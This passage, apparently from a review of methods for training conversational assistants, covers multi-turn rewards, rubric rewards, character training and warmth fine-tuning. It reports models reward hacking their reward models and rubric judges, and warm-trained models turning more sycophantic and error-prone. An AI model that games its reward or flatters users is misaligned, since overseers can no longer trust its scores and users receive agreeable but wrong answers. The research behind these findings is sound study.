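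The benchmark also overlaps with the penalties. The largest gain was on the scale for natural, non-formulaic replies. The model that proposed the penalties was also the benchmark's judge. Two other judge models rated the same conversations and found a gap at least as large, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. No patient or psychologist rated the final models.

Baldo and colleagues tried two other ways to prevent reward hacking. First, they trained the model on conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four replies in each. They thought the reward model might give repeated openings lower scores if its input included the earlier replies. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned. But the reward was the average of the scores for single replies, so this experiment doesn't test a reward for the conversation as a whole.

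Second, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs in which a reply with none of the known habits was preferred to a reply with one. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and the model trained with it learned to exploit it through mostly different habits. Dynalize outperformed the reward model alone in both experiments.

These results are a problem for Cheng's proposal to train mainly on prohibitions, which relied on the list of prohibitions becoming stable. In the counselling run, new penalties were still appearing at steps 182 and 187. Some of the list's growth is repetition, since five of the 20 penalties describe some form of unrequested explanation. But the new habits after retraining suggest that a list made for one reward model may not suit the next.

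### Why the best reply at each turn may not give the best conversation

Averaging the scores of single replies leaves another problem. Suppose an assistant will send three replies about the wedding speech, and it can either write a draft immediately or first ask who will attend. A rater scores each reply as it arrives, and each reply after the first is the best one available at that point.

| First reply | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Total |
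|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draft | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| A question | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The draft is the better first reply, because the question gives the man nothing he can use yet. But the draft includes the story about his brother, so the assistant has to use its next two replies to repair it. If the assistant asks the question first, the man mentions the quarrel, and the draft that follows needs only polishing.

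The same rater and scores can produce opposite habits, depending on whether training rewards only the immediate reply or the total. If it rewards only the immediate reply, the gap of 0.3 at β = 10 multiplies the odds of drafting by e³, or about 20. If it rewards the total, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of asking by e⁴, or about 55.

Even adding up the scores of individual replies can mislead. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes an article's introduction in one reply and its conclusion in another. Each may be good by itself, but the two may not fit together, and the reader cares about the finished article.

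### Rewards from simulated continuations

Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by what follows it. A simulated user, who has a goal that the assistant can't see, continues the conversation several times from that reply. The reward is the average of R over the resulting conversations, where

R = success at the task − penalty for length + a judge's score for engagement

The simulations usually cover only the next couple of turns, because longer ones take more computation. Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on editing documents, writing programs and solving mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM that took part in the simulations during training.

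| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap with target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement when editing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The large rise in engagement is weak evidence, since the training rewarded engagement and an automatic judge measured it. The document score is BLEU, which measures word overlap, though here it at least compares the output with a specific article that the simulated user wants. The other gains are modest, and the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks.

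A comparison between rewards gives better evidence that the horizon matters. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models on success, length and engagement judged immediately after each reply. This worked less well than judging the same components after simulated continuations.

In one programming conversation, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. CollabLLM first asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the quick answer higher, but the reward that included continuations of the conversation was higher for the question, because it led to a correct program.

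Wu and colleagues then tested the models with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, versus 39.3% for the original. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's rose as the conversation went on.

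This study is more informative than the simulations, because a habit that exploits a simulated user may annoy a real person. But it measured how satisfied people were at the time, and its participants all came with a writing task. One of them complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", but the study didn't measure sycophancy, which an engagement score might reward.

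The training also made CollabLLM ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. Some participants said it asked them to repeat things they had already told it.

### Comparing whole conversations

In an earlier experiment, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had raters compare two finished conversations instead of two single replies. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, they argue that a rater often can't tell whether a direct answer or a request for details is better without seeing the user's response and what the assistant does with it.

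Their method also does without the Bradley–Terry formula, which assigns every conversation a score. It instead looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

No other policy can be preferred to this one more than half the time, even if preferences form a cycle. In practice, the objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. During training, the current model produces two conversations, a preference model estimates which is better, and the update makes the replies in the preferred conversation more likely.

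Shani and colleagues tested this on invented lessons in which a teacher doesn't know how the student likes to learn. In one example, a student who needs discussion becomes anxious when the teacher insists on lecturing. Although the paper's title refers to human feedback, language models supplied all the preferences. The trained models were very small by current standards, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

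Using a reward model trained on whole conversations led to better lessons than using one trained on single replies. Google's Gemini Ultra, acting as judge, chose the lessons from whole-conversation training 55% of the time for the smaller model and 82% for the larger. For the smaller model, training directly on preferences, without a reward model, raised the figure to 72%.

The researchers also tried a compromise, which labelled single replies by continuing both versions of the conversation to the end and comparing the results. This did no better than judging the replies directly. They suggest that such labels become outdated as the model changes, because they depend on how the old model would have continued the conversation. CollabLLM can avoid this by running new simulations with the model in training. This brought small gains over training on conversations collected in advance, such as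 16.5% instead of 15.5% on mathematics.

### Which reply deserves the credit?

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. If the wedding speech turns out well after ten replies, simple training gives equal credit to the useful question at the start and a clumsy joke near the end.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the credit automatically. They train a second model to predict the final score of a conversation. Its internal probabilities also yield a number c_k for each reply k, and the reply's share of the score is

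share of reply k = exp(c_k / η) / Σ exp(c_j / η)

The setting η controls how unequal the shares are. With η = 1 and values of 1, 0 and 0 for three replies, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. If the conversation scored 0.8, the first reply would receive 0.46 and the others 0.17 each.

With one common training algorithm, this raised accuracy in mathematics tutoring to 32.5%, from 29.1% when every reply received the full score. Correct diagnoses in medical conversations rose from 65.1% to 69.2%. Simulated users played the students and patients. Three human experts chose the best and worst replies in 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of their 64 choices, where chance would give 16. The method can therefore find many of the important turns, but it measures importance only by the final score. If that score rewards a flattering conversation, the method will give the most credit to the replies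 that contributed most to it.

### More conversations in the training data

Some failures in long conversations may come from too little training on them rather than from the reward. Graf and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 7B, whose original training data consisted mostly of single exchanges. They took existing requests and placed up to seven invented user messages before each one. Some paraphrased the request, as if the user were dissatisfied with the first answer, and others asked related questions. GPT-4.1 wrote each message independently, so the researchers didn't need a simulated user to react to every reply.

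The table shows the effect on their "Self" score, where 50 means a model answers as well in conversation as in a single turn.

| Training | Self score | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 added conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary preference training | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 20,000 added conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

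Extra fine-tuning narrowed the gap but made the model worse at single-turn tests. Adding conversations to the preference data avoided this decline. The new conversations improved the score even when they made up less than 5% of that data. The 20,000 conversations in the last row included some in which a language model talked to itself.

Each reward in these experiments was still based on a single reply, so a longer horizon can't explain the gain. GPT-4.1 was the judge and had also written some of the preferred replies, which could bias the scores towards its style. The Self score removes part of any such bias because it compares a model with itself. Each test request makes sense by itself, so the experiment can't show whether the training would help when a model has to combine details from several messages.

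### Rewards from written rubrics

Developers can use a rubric to write down what they want instead of inferring it from comparisons. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things the reply should avoid, and a judge model checks whether the criterion applies to the reply. The reward is the weight of the criteria the reply handled correctly, divided by the total weight.

For example, a rubric for the wedding speech might give 3 points for mentioning both grandmothers, 2 for naming the bride, 1 for staying under 400 words and −2 for mentioning the brother. A 450-word speech that meets the other requirements scores (3 + 2 + 0 + 2)/8, or 0.875, where the last 2 is for leaving out the brother. A developer can see that the speech lost a point for length, whereas a reward model's single number wouldn't show the reason. But a dull 390-word speech would also score 1 if it met the other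 three requirements.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions, and the researchers looked at whether all three disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied.

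With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or treated a related topic as the right one.

Training with a stronger judge did not fix the problems caused by omissions in the rubric. Leading models judging with the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kinds of judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they had no rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

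The structure of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% depended on its claims being true or on leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is easy to list facts an answer should mention but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead or ramble. They haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline, which would require training again with different weights. They also tested questions with a factual core rather than open-ended dialogue, and relied on model judges.

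The researchers did find a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model learned to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the three checkers' scores peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it would not have shown when to stop.

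Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a known bias to identify when a model begins to exploit it. Randomly omitting criteria may stop a model from relying on any one of them, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric. Experts may also disagree about which criteria to write, as the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries shows.

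### Training on a written character

A description of a character covers more situations than a rubric for one request. Anthropic and OpenAI both train assistants on written accounts of how they should behave, but neither has published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version and used it to give three small models each of 11 characters, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. It has three stages:

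1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous character is that it finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answers them without it. Direct preference optimisation then favours the larger model's answers.
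3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these texts.

The third stage adds details that the researchers never wrote. For example, the version of Llama trained to be nonchalant claimed its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". These details can make a character more coherent, but they also mean the developer has not reviewed everything the model learns about the character.

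Maiya and colleagues measured the result without asking models to describe themselves. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice, and a judge model guessed the choice from the reply. Across about 150 traits, the average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the same constitution led different models to similar characters.

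The trained characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created with a system prompt or activation steering. Activation capping keeps a model near its existing default, whereas this training changes the default. That could help with persona drift, but a character that resists hostile prompts may still drift in a long, friendly conversation.

Ten statements can't settle every conflict between them. The "flourishing" character tells hard truths and puts human welfare first, while the "loving" one validates feelings and offers hope. At turn 20 of the wedding conversation, the flourishing character might ask the man to consider his brother's side, and the loving one might comfort him. A developer who wanted both qualities would still have to decide which should take priority.

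### When training for warmth increases errors

Changing an assistant's manner can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies. The rewriting instructions, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, but to preserve every factual detail.

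The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When users said they were sad, the difference grew to 11.9 points.

Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was about 7 points when the user stated no belief, so roughly 4 of the 11 points seem to come from extra agreement with the user.

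Several controls support warmth as the cause of the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt produced similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

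This training used no reward model and no comparisons between replies, so preference-based training isn't the only way to make an assistant more sycophantic. Preference-based training may still have contributed, because the models had already gone through their developers' usual training, and the warm examples could have strengthened a habit learned then. GPT-4o might also have softened some corrections while rewriting the replies, although the researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies for changes in content.

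The evidence on sycophancy is stronger here than in most training experiments because the questions have known answers. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers checked its grades against human judgments of 470 outputs. But the prompts were single messages with an added line about the user's feelings, not long conversations, and most personal advice can't be checked against a known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that, in personal dilemmas, warm models are also more likely to approve of users when they shouldn't.

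Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Maiya and colleagues also found little or no change on common benchmarks after training their characters, but that result can't rule out the kind of errors found in the warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.
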